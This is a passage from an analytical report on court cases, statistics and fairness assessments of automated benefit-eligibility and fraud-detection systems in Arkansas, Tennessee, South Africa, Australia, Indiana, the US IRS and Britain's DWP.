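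The courts nevertheless decided the case on other grounds. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in the recipients' favour. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that on 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had not given the public notice that state law requires before an agency adopts a rule. Within days the department issued an emergency rule that used the same method. Griffen blocked that rule too, because recipients would probably lose hours before they had a chance to comment (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). Two days later he held the department in contempt.

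In April 2019 the supreme court reversed the contempt finding, holding that the department had made the emergency rule properly and so had not violated the injunction, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Chief Justice John Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the judge's order. By then the department had adopted another rule, this time with proper notice, and the lower court had lifted the injunction. The Arkansas Supreme Court therefore dismissed the department's other appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

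The Contrarian's description of the algorithm as "struck down in court" is accurate but easy to misread. Griffen faulted how the department had adopted the formula and did not rule that it gave people too little care. The errors in the software became public only because the case let lawyers ask about them.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

A federal court in Tennessee looked much more closely at how a system worked. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, uses a system built by Deloitte to decide who qualifies. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled for a class of people who had lost coverage, finding that the state had violated federal Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and disability law. He found that the system often failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and made wrong eligibility decisions. He wrote that people entitled to coverage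 should not need luck, perseverance and zealous lawyering to get it.

The class sued in 2020 and waited more than four years for this ruling. The class action had an advantage over individual appeals because the judge could consider the faults together. A hearing officer who sees that one family was placed in the wrong household will probably correct that family's record and close the file.

### South Africa's bank-account test

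South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough to live on. It now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that private companies built the application website and WhatsApp service, but the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) assessed the applications itself. People must apply online, and the agency rechecks their means every month.

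The agency uses two automated checks. It first searches government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs that the applicant has another source of money. It then asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If the total exceeds 624 rand, the applicant gets nothing. Under rules from April 2022, the agency follows the bank's answer if the two checks conflict.

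The bank check counts money regardless of why it arrived. If a woman with no income receives 650 rand from a cousin to buy school shoes for the cousin's children, she exceeds the limit and loses her grant for the month. If she passes the money to her unemployed brother to buy the shoes, he may lose his grant too. The applicants in the court case complained of this kind of double counting within households.

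The database check has a different weakness, which is that its records can be out of date. Someone who lost her job last year may still appear in the unemployment insurance records as employed. Researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit reported in October 2021 that the data were one to two years old, which suggested that the agency was rejecting 35 per cent of the people who qualified, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. This estimate predates the 2022 rules, so it does not measure the error rate of the current checks.

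The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. Judge Leonard Twala ruled mostly in their favour in the Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He found that

- the agency must let people apply at its offices as well as online,
- "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the applicant has a legal right to receive, so gifts and one-off payments do not count,
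- the rules allowing the database and bank checks were unconstitutional and invalid,
- people must be able to bring new evidence on appeal.

His finding on the databases is the most secure, because both sides accepted that the records were unreliable. The state argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also noted that SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports. But he rejected one of the applicants' complaints, finding nothing wrong with asking people how much money they had received, as long as the agency ignored money that was not income or support.

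Twala also held that the state had meant the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. That intent is harder to prove. The government knew that about 18.3 million people might qualify and budgeted for far fewer. But a treasury that sincerely wanted to stop fraud might also have chosen a bank check, which would have been just as inaccurate.

The immediate fall in approvals under the 2022 rules came with a fall in applications and no rise in the share refused. Between March and April of that year, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, so the approval rate stayed at 69 per cent. Refusals became more common later, and by March 2023 the agency was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications, or 59 per cent.

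### The state's appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled when the Department of Social Development later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, and the checks have continued. The department has held back a planned policy on permanent income support because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

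The Treasury's main argument is about money and the separation of powers. It told the court that the changes could cost between 93 billion and 139 billion rand a year and that Twala had effectively told the government how to spend it (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). In its written appeal, it objects that he treated temporary relief as a general programme against poverty (allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*). Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, answered that the large figures assume the largest possible increases, whereas a rise of 20 rand in 2024 had cost only about 2 billion. He added that a government that wants to pay fewer people should openly change who is eligible. He seems right about the checks, because a limited budget can justify a lower income limit but not counting a cousin's money for shoes as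 a wage.

About 15 million people are on the system, and Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, warned that replacing the automated process with officials would cause "administrative paralysis". If officials spent fifteen minutes on each person every month, the agency would need around 25,000 full-time caseworkers. But nobody had asked for officials to take over every case. Brickhill said that the right to apply in person was an extra option for new applicants who could not apply online, and existing recipients would stay on the system. The order against both automated checks is more disruptive, because the agency would have to find another way to verify means. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Van Eeden told the court payments would stop while the agency redesigned the programme.

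The agency cannot return to an earlier procedure for this grant, because the grant was digital from the start. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley accepts that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but argues that agencies must monitor them. A middle course would be to use the bank check to find cases for an official to examine, as Australia did with its computer matching before Robodebt.

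### The assessor who cannot change the result

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, funds care for older people at home. An assessor visits and enters details of the person's mobility, thinking, daily life and wider circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool scores these details and applies rules to put the person in one of eight funding classes. Assessors may depart from the result only in a few predefined situations, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

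Legally, a person still makes the decision, unlike under the disability legislation that Parliament passed in 2026. According to emails in the Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an "assessment delegate" sets the class under section 78 of the Aged Care Act but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, so she has formal authority but no discretion. She also cannot easily adjust the inputs she controls to reach a fairer result, because the government has not released the tool's technical specifications and she may not know which answers affect the result.

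Assessors had expected to have the power to override the tool, but that power was removed without public consultation when the programme began, according to HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

It is also unclear how well the government tested the algorithm. Officials told a Senate committee that development began in 2020 and included a small trial in 2022 with actors playing older people, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Aged Care Guide reports from another hearing that the government never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts could be true if the actors helped to test the questionnaire and nobody tested the funding rules on real applicants.

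The government defends the tool as a way to give people with the same needs the same funding, whoever assesses them and wherever they live. This is a serious argument, because assessors who can raise a person's funding class may do so for people who are articulate or have persistent relatives. But the tool ensures only that the same answers lead to the same class, and two assessors may still score the same person's memory differently. Consistency also doesn't help if the rules leave out something important. Suppose a man scores one point below the next class, and his wife, who provides most of his care, is about to have an operation. If the tool gives this too little weight, it will do so for everyone in his position.

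In April 2026 the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned ministers that the aged care assessment algorithm was failing to identify key risks adequately, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* includes another criticism, that the tool combines 11 validated measures whose error rates compound. Whether they compound depends on how the tool combines the measures. If it adds up the scores, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if one wrong score can block a higher class, the errors accumulate. Outsiders need the specifications to find out which method the tool uses.

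The department registered around 800 requests for internal review in the programme's first months (834 in one count), and Aged Care Guide later reported a total of 989. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) objects that the investigation covers the complaints and not the tool itself, which would be left to the department's own A$18 million review. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed a letter asking the government to restore human oversight, and a bill in the Senate would let assessors use their professional judgement again. In June the government offered an administrative change, which HelloCare dismissed as modest because it did not restore that judgement.

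A department official told senators that assessors complained mostly about losing the override and less about the outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because assessors usually want an override when they think an outcome is wrong. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reports that Adrian Morgan, who manages a care provider in Queensland, said 37 per cent of its requests for higher funding now fail, whereas almost none did before November. Evidence from providers also needs caution, because they earn more when their clients get more funding, and a process that almost never refused a request may have been too generous.

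### What each legal argument can win

People challenge automated eligibility decisions with several kinds of legal argument, which lead to different results. Anna Berg could use any of them against the thirty-day rule that counts her brother as part of her household.

| Legal ground | Anna's argument | What she could win | Where claimants have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rule-making | The agency never published the thirty-day rule or asked for comments | The agency must stop using the rule until it adopts it properly | Arkansas |
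| Notice and reasons | The letter gives an amount and never mentions her brother | A letter that explains the calculation | Tennessee |
| Rationality | Registering an address to receive post does not make someone part of a household | The agency must stop relying on the register in this way | South Africa |
| Access to appeal | The agency will not look at her brother's new lease | A fresh decision that takes the lease into account | South Africa, Tennessee |

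A rule-making violation is usually the easiest to prove, because a judge only has to check whether the agency took the required steps. It is also the easiest for the agency to fix. Arkansas tried to bring back the same formula within days, and an agency that takes public comments may still adopt its rule unchanged. But nurses or claimants who read a draft rule may notice that it overlooks a condition such as diabetes before anyone loses care.

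Claimants need notice and reasons before they can use the other arguments effectively. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. In South Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal to assist the court, argued that each refusal must come with individual, intelligible reasons. The state replied that it does tell unsuccessful applicants why they failed. If the agency tells an applicant that the bank check found income, it has given her a reason, but she cannot dispute it unless she knows which deposit the agency means.

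A challenge to the rationality of a method can change the result for everyone. It also brings the court closest to decisions about public spending, and governments have strong reasons to appeal. The Australian rules would make such a challenge harder in an individual case, because a delegate who follows the prescribed method has done what the law requires. An older person would probably have to challenge the rules rather than the delegate's decision.

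A right of appeal helps only the people who use it, and it works badly if it repeats the original check. Twala ordered the South African government to admit new evidence, which the state had already conceded was necessary. If only that part of his order survived, the woman with the shoe money could show the tribunal her cousin's message, but she would still lose her grant first and have to appeal each time it happened.

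Court cases may also leave out systems that make the same mistakes with people who have no organization to help them sue. Legal Aid of Arkansas represented the recipients in the Arkansas case, and a think tank with its own researchers brought the South African case.

### Why appeal figures say little about error

Brickhill told the appeal court that South Africans lodge about a million appeals a month over the grant, that 99 per cent of them fail, and that this should be a "massive red flag". The official responsible for the appeals has treated a similar outcome as a sign of careful checking. The Citizen quotes him as saying that most appellants now realise an appeal may not help, because the department is conducting appropriate checks. The department had earlier reported that about 2 per cent of some 10 million appeals succeeded, although the 112,000 approvals reported in Graaff-Reinet Advertiser's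 *Sassa turns down over 98%* (2024) would be nearer 1 per cent.

The success rate alone cannot show who is right. If the tribunal never overturns a correct refusal, the success rate equals the share of appellants whom the agency wrongly refused, multiplied by the chance that the tribunal corrects a wrong refusal. A success rate of 1 per cent would result if the agency wrongly refused 1 per cent of appellants and the tribunal corrected every mistake. It would also result if the agency wrongly refused a third of appellants and the tribunal corrected only 3 per cent of the mistakes. The ban on new evidence makes a low correction rate much more likely, because a tribunal that looks at the same deposit will tend to reach the same answer, but it does not show how many appellants were wrongly refused.

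The million appeals a month can also include the same people repeatedly, because the agency decides the grant monthly and someone with the same problem all year may appeal twelve times. People who never apply are missing from these figures. In a survey in the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), a quarter of those who had never received the grant in its current form had not applied, although on average 70 per cent of these had been eligible in any given month. Some thought they qualified but expected the agency to refuse them. If people hear that 99 per cent of appeals fail, more of them may expect refusal and not apply, and the number of appeals could fall while the checks remain just as inaccurate.

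Surveys can find such people, but their results also need careful reading. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), who work for the institute that brought the court case, estimate in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* that the grant misses about half of the people it is meant for. A briefing by UBIC (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a basic income, cites a survey of 900 excluded people in which 90 per cent of the exclusions were wrong. Everyone in that survey was living below a poverty line, so most were likely to qualify. The survey left out better-off applicants whom the agency had refused correctly, so the figure does not mean that 90 per cent of all refusals are wrong.

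The rate of changed decisions in Australia's review figures also depends on which requests are counted. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It changed the decision in 132 cases and affirmed it in 92. Claimants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. The published outcomes do not account for the other 65. The department therefore changed 13 per cent of the decisions that people had asked it to review, 22 per cent of those it had finalised, or 59 per cent of those it is known to have either changed or affirmed. None of these percentages is the tool's error rate, because people who doubted their result were more likely to ask for a review, and some of those who withdrew may have had good cases but no energy to continue. A reviewer bound by the same rules can also correct a wrong answer on the form more easily than a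 fault in the formula.

The increase in requests is more informative. They rose from about 14 a month under the old assessment system (170 in 2024–25) to roughly 140 a month under the new one. Publicity and the change of programme may explain part of this, but a tenfold rise is a good reason to investigate.

Statistics on successful appeals can hide serious failures. The Contrarian describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system cut off her benefits because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, and the statistics count her case as a mistake that the appeal process corrected.

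A random audit like those in the formal models would give a much better estimate if it included refusals that nobody had appealed and let each person explain the money in their account.

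## Statistical studies of systems in use

Claimants who give up do not appear in court records or appeal figures, but economists can sometimes count them by comparing places that automated with places that did not. Indiana unintentionally made such a comparison possible. In December 2006 it signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications and renewals for its main welfare programmes. IBM's system went live in 59 of the state's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, and was never introduced in the other 33.

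### Indiana, county by county

Before the change, a caseworker in the county office was responsible for a set of families and helped them with the forms in person. Under IBM's system, people applied online or by telephone, and each task went into a computerised queue, so callers spoke to a different worker every time. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. State officials still made the final decision on eligibility, but they relied on what the call centres had collected, and a missing document was often enough to refuse an application.

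Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, studied food vouchers (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid, using the benefit records of nearly 3 million people linked to their tax data. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the automated counties with the change elsewhere. Suppose one county's caseload falls from 1,000 to 950 after automation, while a similar county's caseload rises from 1,000 to 1,100 without it because of a recession. The estimated effect is the gap between 950 and 1,100, about 14 per cent, although the visible fall is only 5 per cent. The comparison matters in Indiana because the financial crisis was pushing caseloads up just as IBM's system was introduced.

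The method assumes that caseloads in both sets of counties would have moved in parallel without IBM. This is plausible because their SNAP caseloads had moved together for the previous 18 years, through several recessions. However, the state did not choose the counties at random. It began with small rural ones, and the automated counties were poorer on average. Wu and Meyer left the two most populous counties out of the comparison because they resembled none of the automated ones.

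| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Enrolment one year after automation | Average effect over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −19.0% | No difference |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

Most of the difference between the programmes comes from people leaving. Automation reduced the monthly rate at which people joined by a similar amount in all three. But for every 1,000 recipients, it caused about ten more to leave TANF each month, seven more to leave SNAP, and hardly any more to leave Medicaid. TANF recipients had to prove their eligibility most often, so they had the most chances to fail. They were also poorer, which might have explained the pattern, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who were on all three programmes when the rollout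 began. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 per cent for TANF, 4.2 per cent for SNAP and almost nothing for Medicaid. The same people kept one benefit and lost another, so the renewal rules are the better explanation.

### Who lost benefits

As in Trelleborg, the fall in enrolment alone can't show whether automation succeeded. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the old system plagued by fraud and error, but the data on who left make it hard to believe that the fall came from fixing those problems. Compared with people who left SNAP in other counties, those who left in the automated counties had incomes 7.9 per cent lower in the years before the change, and their disability rate was 5.1 per cent higher. The opposite would have happened if the system had mainly removed people who earned too much.

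The pattern reversed at the application stage. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 per cent lower than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that the applicants who gave up were better off, though some of them may also have been entitled to benefits. Overall, SNAP recipients in the automated counties became slightly poorer relative to those in other counties. An official who checked only that average would have concluded that the programme was better targeted, even though some of its neediest recipients were losing their benefits at renewal.

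The state halted the rollout in January 2009 because the system was performing poorly. Call centres had left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. According to Virginia Eubanks, whose account Wu and Meyer cite, nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing by early 2009, and workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing a case to make their processing times look better. Indiana demanded an improvement plan, then ended the contract in December 2009. Local offices again determined eligibility, and people had more chances to see a caseworker. The reversal probably cost less than it would have a year later, because the counties that had never switched held more than half of the state's caseload.

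Enrolment recovered unevenly. The TANF gap closed, partly because adults can receive TANF for only a limited time, so most of those affected would have left by then anyway. Wu and Meyer stress that Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower four years later, but this is the weakest of their main findings. Indiana switched whole groups of counties at once, so the 59 counties are not independent pieces of evidence. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this by treating the state as six regions, the Medicaid estimates were no longer statistically significant, while the short-run falls in SNAP and TANF remained significant at the 10 per cent level.

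The estimates also combine the effects of everything that changed at the same time, including the use of a private contractor, the untrained call-centre staff and the scanning of old paper files. They can't show what effect the same software would have had with enough people to answer the telephone.

### When silence keeps people enrolled

Automation has also raised take-up. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied health insurance in Massachusetts, in research that Wu and Meyer cite as a contrast to their own. The state used to enrol people automatically in a free health plan if they had qualified for one but had not picked an insurer. When it stopped, enrolment fell by about a third. The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

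Massachusetts already had the information it needed, so it could act without requiring another form. People who did nothing got insurance in Massachusetts but lost their benefits in Indiana. Remote processing by itself seems to matter less. Avraham Ebenstein and Kevin Stange found that take-up of American unemployment insurance barely changed when states moved claims from offices to telephone and internet.

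Medicaid uses the same idea for renewals. A state must first try to renew a person's cover from data it already holds, such as wage records, and may ask for documents only if that fails. This removes the step at which Indiana lost people, but the software still has to apply the right test. In 2023 the federal government found that systems in about 30 states were checking whole families instead of each person. A child could therefore lose cover because a parent earned too much for adult Medicaid, even though the income limits for children are higher. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, regained cover.

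Automatic renewal can keep paying people who no longer qualify. Whether its benefits outweigh that risk depends on how current the data are. The tax office receives a record of Anna Berg's wage every month, but the population register could go on listing her brother at her address long after he has moved out.

### Whom the US tax authority audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements low earnings, is the largest cash benefit for poorer households in the United States. People claim it on their tax returns, some of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. In 2014 a program called the Dependent Database used rules and risk scores to pick about three-quarters of the EITC returns that were audited, and no official reviewed its choices. The IRS conducted nearly all of these audits by post and held up the refund in about two-thirds of them. A claimant who doesn't reply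 generally loses the credit.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. For example, suppose 12 per cent of taxpayers are Black, and one taxpayer has a first name three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname twice as common, and a neighbourhood where Black people are twice as likely as others to live. The odds that she is Black rise from 12:88 to 144:88, a probability of 62 per cent. This assumes the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

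The two ways to turn such probabilities into audit rates can give very different answers. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. In the first, each taxpayer has an 80 per cent chance of being Black and the IRS audits 20 people. In the second, the chance is 20 per cent and the IRS audits eight.

- One method divides the audits according to the probabilities. It assigns 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6 audits to the 1,000 taxpayers expected to be Black and 10.4 to the other 1,000, a gap of 0.72 percentage points.
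- The other draws a straight line. The audit rate rises by 1.2 points when the probability rises by 60 points, so it would rise by 2 points between a probability of zero and certainty.

The first method gives too small a gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with similar names and addresses. The second gives too large a gap if living in the first neighbourhood raises the risk of an audit for people of every race. Elzayn and colleagues tested both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

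On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of everyone else, a rate 2.9 times as high. On the higher estimate, the ratio is 4.7. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown. Most of the gap arises among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of the others.

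### The choice of target

Black claimants under-reported more tax on average, which could explain part of the gap in audit rates, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had under-reported similar amounts. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits would have found on returns that the IRS had not audited. They avoided the problem of selective labels by using nearly 72,000 IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. They then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 per cent of EITC returns, the actual audit rate.

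| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Audits that find under-reporting | Average found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Largest total under-reporting, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| Largest total under-reporting, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
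| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 |

The gap in selection rates between Black claimants and others reverses when the target changes. One predictive model selects Black claimants at more than twice the rate of others, while the other selects them at about a quarter of the rate of others. The two models find something wrong about equally often, so a manager who compared only their hit rates would have little reason to prefer either.

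The people who owe the biggest sums have substantial business income and hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC. Few of them are Black. Overclaimed credits mostly come from mistakes about children, such as claiming a child who lived elsewhere for more than half the year. Black claimants make these mistakes more often, perhaps because the rules suit married couples best and fewer Black parents are married. For example, an unmarried man who supports his partner's child generally can't claim that child.

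The IRS keeps its algorithm secret, so the evidence about what causes the actual gap is indirect. Official documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits. The simulated credit model produces a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.96. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be only 1.08 points. The rest seems to come partly from prediction errors. One likely source of these errors is birth records, which the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are. These records are much more likely to lack the father's name for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

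The credit target appeals to a tax authority because its audits are cheap. An EITC audit costs the IRS about 23 dollars, or 370 if the return shows substantial business income. Switching to total under-reporting would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost from about 33 dollars to 345. On the averages in the table, the IRS would then find 29 dollars for each dollar it spent on auditing, instead of 178. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because an agency that did fewer audits would keep the ones with the largest sums. Elzayn and colleagues are right that the change would bring in far more than it cost if the IRS kept the number of audits the same. But if the IRS can't hire more auditors and has to measure success per auditor, it has a reason to keep auditing poor families by letter.

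### What the IRS changed

The IRS accepted the main findings. In a letter to the Senate, it said that internal work had validated them and promised to shift attention to high-end tax evasion (IRS, 2023). The commissioner, Daniel Werfel, announced that from October 2023 the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of people who claimed refundable credits. The agency also stopped selecting a fixed number of returns from each category. According to Treasury's Audit Disparities subcommittee (2024), the quotas had led it to select too many returns of some kinds, and it now adjusts its selection as returns come in.

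Cutting the number of audits reduces how many people are affected but doesn't by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and selected them the same way, it would audit 1.50 per cent of Black claimants and 0.52 per cent of the others. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely as the others to be audited.

To change that ratio, the IRS has to change how it selects returns for audit, and its progress there is less clear. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirms the reduction but concludes that the agency still had to define its process for dealing with racial disparity. TIGTA found that the IRS was testing two new selection models and had no results yet. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics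 of audit selection every year. FedScoop reports that Congress's audit office had found a more basic problem in the Dependent Database, where some risk scores differed by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since 2021–22, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to predict which requests are fraudulent. Staff examine the requests it rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay. They don't see the rating and aren't told that the model made the referral, a precaution against automation bias. Referral typically delays the requests they approve by one day.

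DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection, meaning that staff found fraud in 2.9 times as large a share of the referred requests as in a random sample. The assessment does not give either share. If 2 per cent of the sample was fraudulent, about 94 per cent of the model's referrals were false alarms, compared with 42 per cent if 20 per cent of the sample was fraudulent.

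The assessment compares how often the model refers each group's requests and how often staff then refuse to pay. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. Each figure is the group's rate divided by the rate for a comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referrals | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
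| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 concerns only 0.1 per cent of the requests, since people over 66 can rarely claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals are correct much less often.

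DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, so it is satisfied with the result for couples. That judgement is too generous. If the model refers 1,000 of every 100,000 requests from single claimants and 40 per cent of these referrals are correct, 600 are false alarms. From the same number of couples it would refer 830, of which fewer than 10 per cent would be correct. About 750 would be false alarms, more than for single claimants, even though the model refers couples less often.

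Referrals are correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. DWP calls the outcomes equivalent, though it accepts that the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals needs attention. But if the model refers their requests 2.27 times as often and is right no more often, it also produces at least 2.27 times as many false alarms per request. Amsterdam wanted the burden of wrongful investigation under its Smart Check system to be equal across groups, and would have counted this as a failure. DWP can reply that the model also finds about twice as much fraud per request among non-UK nationals, and that a one-day delay is a lighter burden than an investigator's visit.

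In both comparisons, "correct" means that an official refused to pay. If officials are more likely to disbelieve foreigners, the model will seem more accurate for foreigners than it is. Age is the only characteristic protected by equality law that the assessment covers. DWP could not analyse others, such as ethnicity and disability, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its questions about them.

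The published assessment came after years of pressure. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules. It found statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analyses (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

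DWP concluded in July 2025 that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running but decided to retrain it. In August 2026 IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that it had seen confidential evidence that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is reassuring about the model's design but doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, since Amsterdam's model and the American audits both produced gaps between groups without using such data.

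### £1.7 billion and 21 per cent

In 2026 DWP disclosed that it was testing another machine-learning model, to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Officials review the claims and decide what to do about each one. Public argument has centred on two figures reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP says its reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error.

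Both figures can be true, because the first counts money and the second counts reviews. If DWP had carried out a million reviews and found errors in 210,000, it would have needed to prevent an average of about £8,100 in incorrect payments per error to save £1.7 billion. The other 790,000 people would have gone through a review even though their payments were correct.

Neither figure measures the new model, because both describe the review programme as a whole. They could at most serve as a poor baseline. Suppose the model raised the share of reviews that find errors to 30 per cent, but the errors were mostly small and worth £4,000 on average. A million reviews would then save £1.2 billion, almost a third less than before, despite the higher hit rate. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, but what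 counts as good performance depends on which figure the department uses.

A fair trial would use the model and the existing method over the same months, deciding at random which one selects each claim for review. Officials who didn't know which method had selected a claim would then record any overpayment or underpayment. They would also need to record whether a payment stopped because the claimant was not entitled to it or because she had not replied, the distinction that mattered most in Indiana.

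### When the measures disagree

An agency can be misled if it doesn't make that distinction. Suppose the invented office that investigates 600 of its 10,000 monthly claims can choose between two models. Model A selects claims that are likely to contain any error, and the office checks them by letter. Model B selects claims where a large sum may be wrong, and officials interview the claimants.

| Result of 600 investigations | Model A, with letters | Model B, with interviews |
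|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims found | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Overpayments found | €120,000 | €270,000 |
| Entitled claimants who lose their benefit | 60 | 10 |
| Risk of investigation for entitled immigrants, compared with other entitled claimants | Equal | Double |

Model A is more accurate and treats the two groups alike, while Model B finds more money and leads to fewer wrongful refusals. Which is better depends on how much the office cares about each result, so no technical test can settle it.

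The office's accounts can overstate how much a model saves. If each wrongly refused claimant was due 420 euros a month, the office pays her 5,040 euros less over the next year. Recording every stopped payment as a saving would make model A appear to save 422,400 euros and model B 320,400. Model A would then lead on savings as well, but nearly three-quarters of its total is money the office owed to people who didn't answer a letter. The office could find this out with a random audit that included them.

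## Experiments on officials and on the public

Many of the rules that let governments use automated systems rely on an official to catch mistakes. This works only if officials can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Researchers can test that by showing people wrong recommendations and counting how many they follow. They can also describe an automated service to members of the public and ask whether they would accept it. Because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees, the groups being compared should be alike from the start, unlike Indiana's counties.

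### Checking a system that is usually right

The better a system is, the harder it is for an official to improve on it. A caseworker reviewing 1,000 claims might correct 60 per cent of the system's wrong recommendations but mistakenly override 5 per cent of the right ones.

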